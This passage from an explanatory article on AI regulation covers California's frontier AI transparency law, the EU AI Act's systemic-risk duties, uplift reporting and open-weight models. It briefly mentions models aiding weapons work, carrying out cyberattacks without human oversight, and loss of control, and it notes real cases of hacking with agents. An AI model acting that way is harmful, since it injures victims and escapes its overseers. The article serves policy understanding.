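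Screening protects only against projects that need such an order, and in many countries it is voluntary. The 2025 expert panel forecast a lower risk with compulsory screening and well-protected models combined, so its forecast doesn't show how much screening alone would reduce the risk.

### Laws in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Two of the routes to catastrophe in its definition resemble the two ways AI lowers the skill barrier. In the first, a model gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, a model carries out a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight.

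The act requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce such risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't specify which safeguards they must use. Its $1 billion damage threshold is also far above the known cases of hacking with agents. Those cases can still be serious for the victims, such as the owners of the hundred breached websites.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has gone further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce any "systemic" risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A code of practice that developers can follow to comply lists four systemic risks, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

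Neither law specifically requires a trial with human participants. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators make developers report how much uplift their models give, which would fill part of that gap. Such reporting would require agreement on how to measure uplift, but the existing trials differ in almost every respect.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for regulators, because a regulator can fine a developer after a bad release but copies of the model stay on other people's computers. The EU AI Act exempts some of these models from paperwork, but not those with systemic risk, so developers have to assess powerful models before offering them in Europe. The White House has a voluntary scheme to review leading models for hacking risk, but according to The Next Web, it reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models so far.
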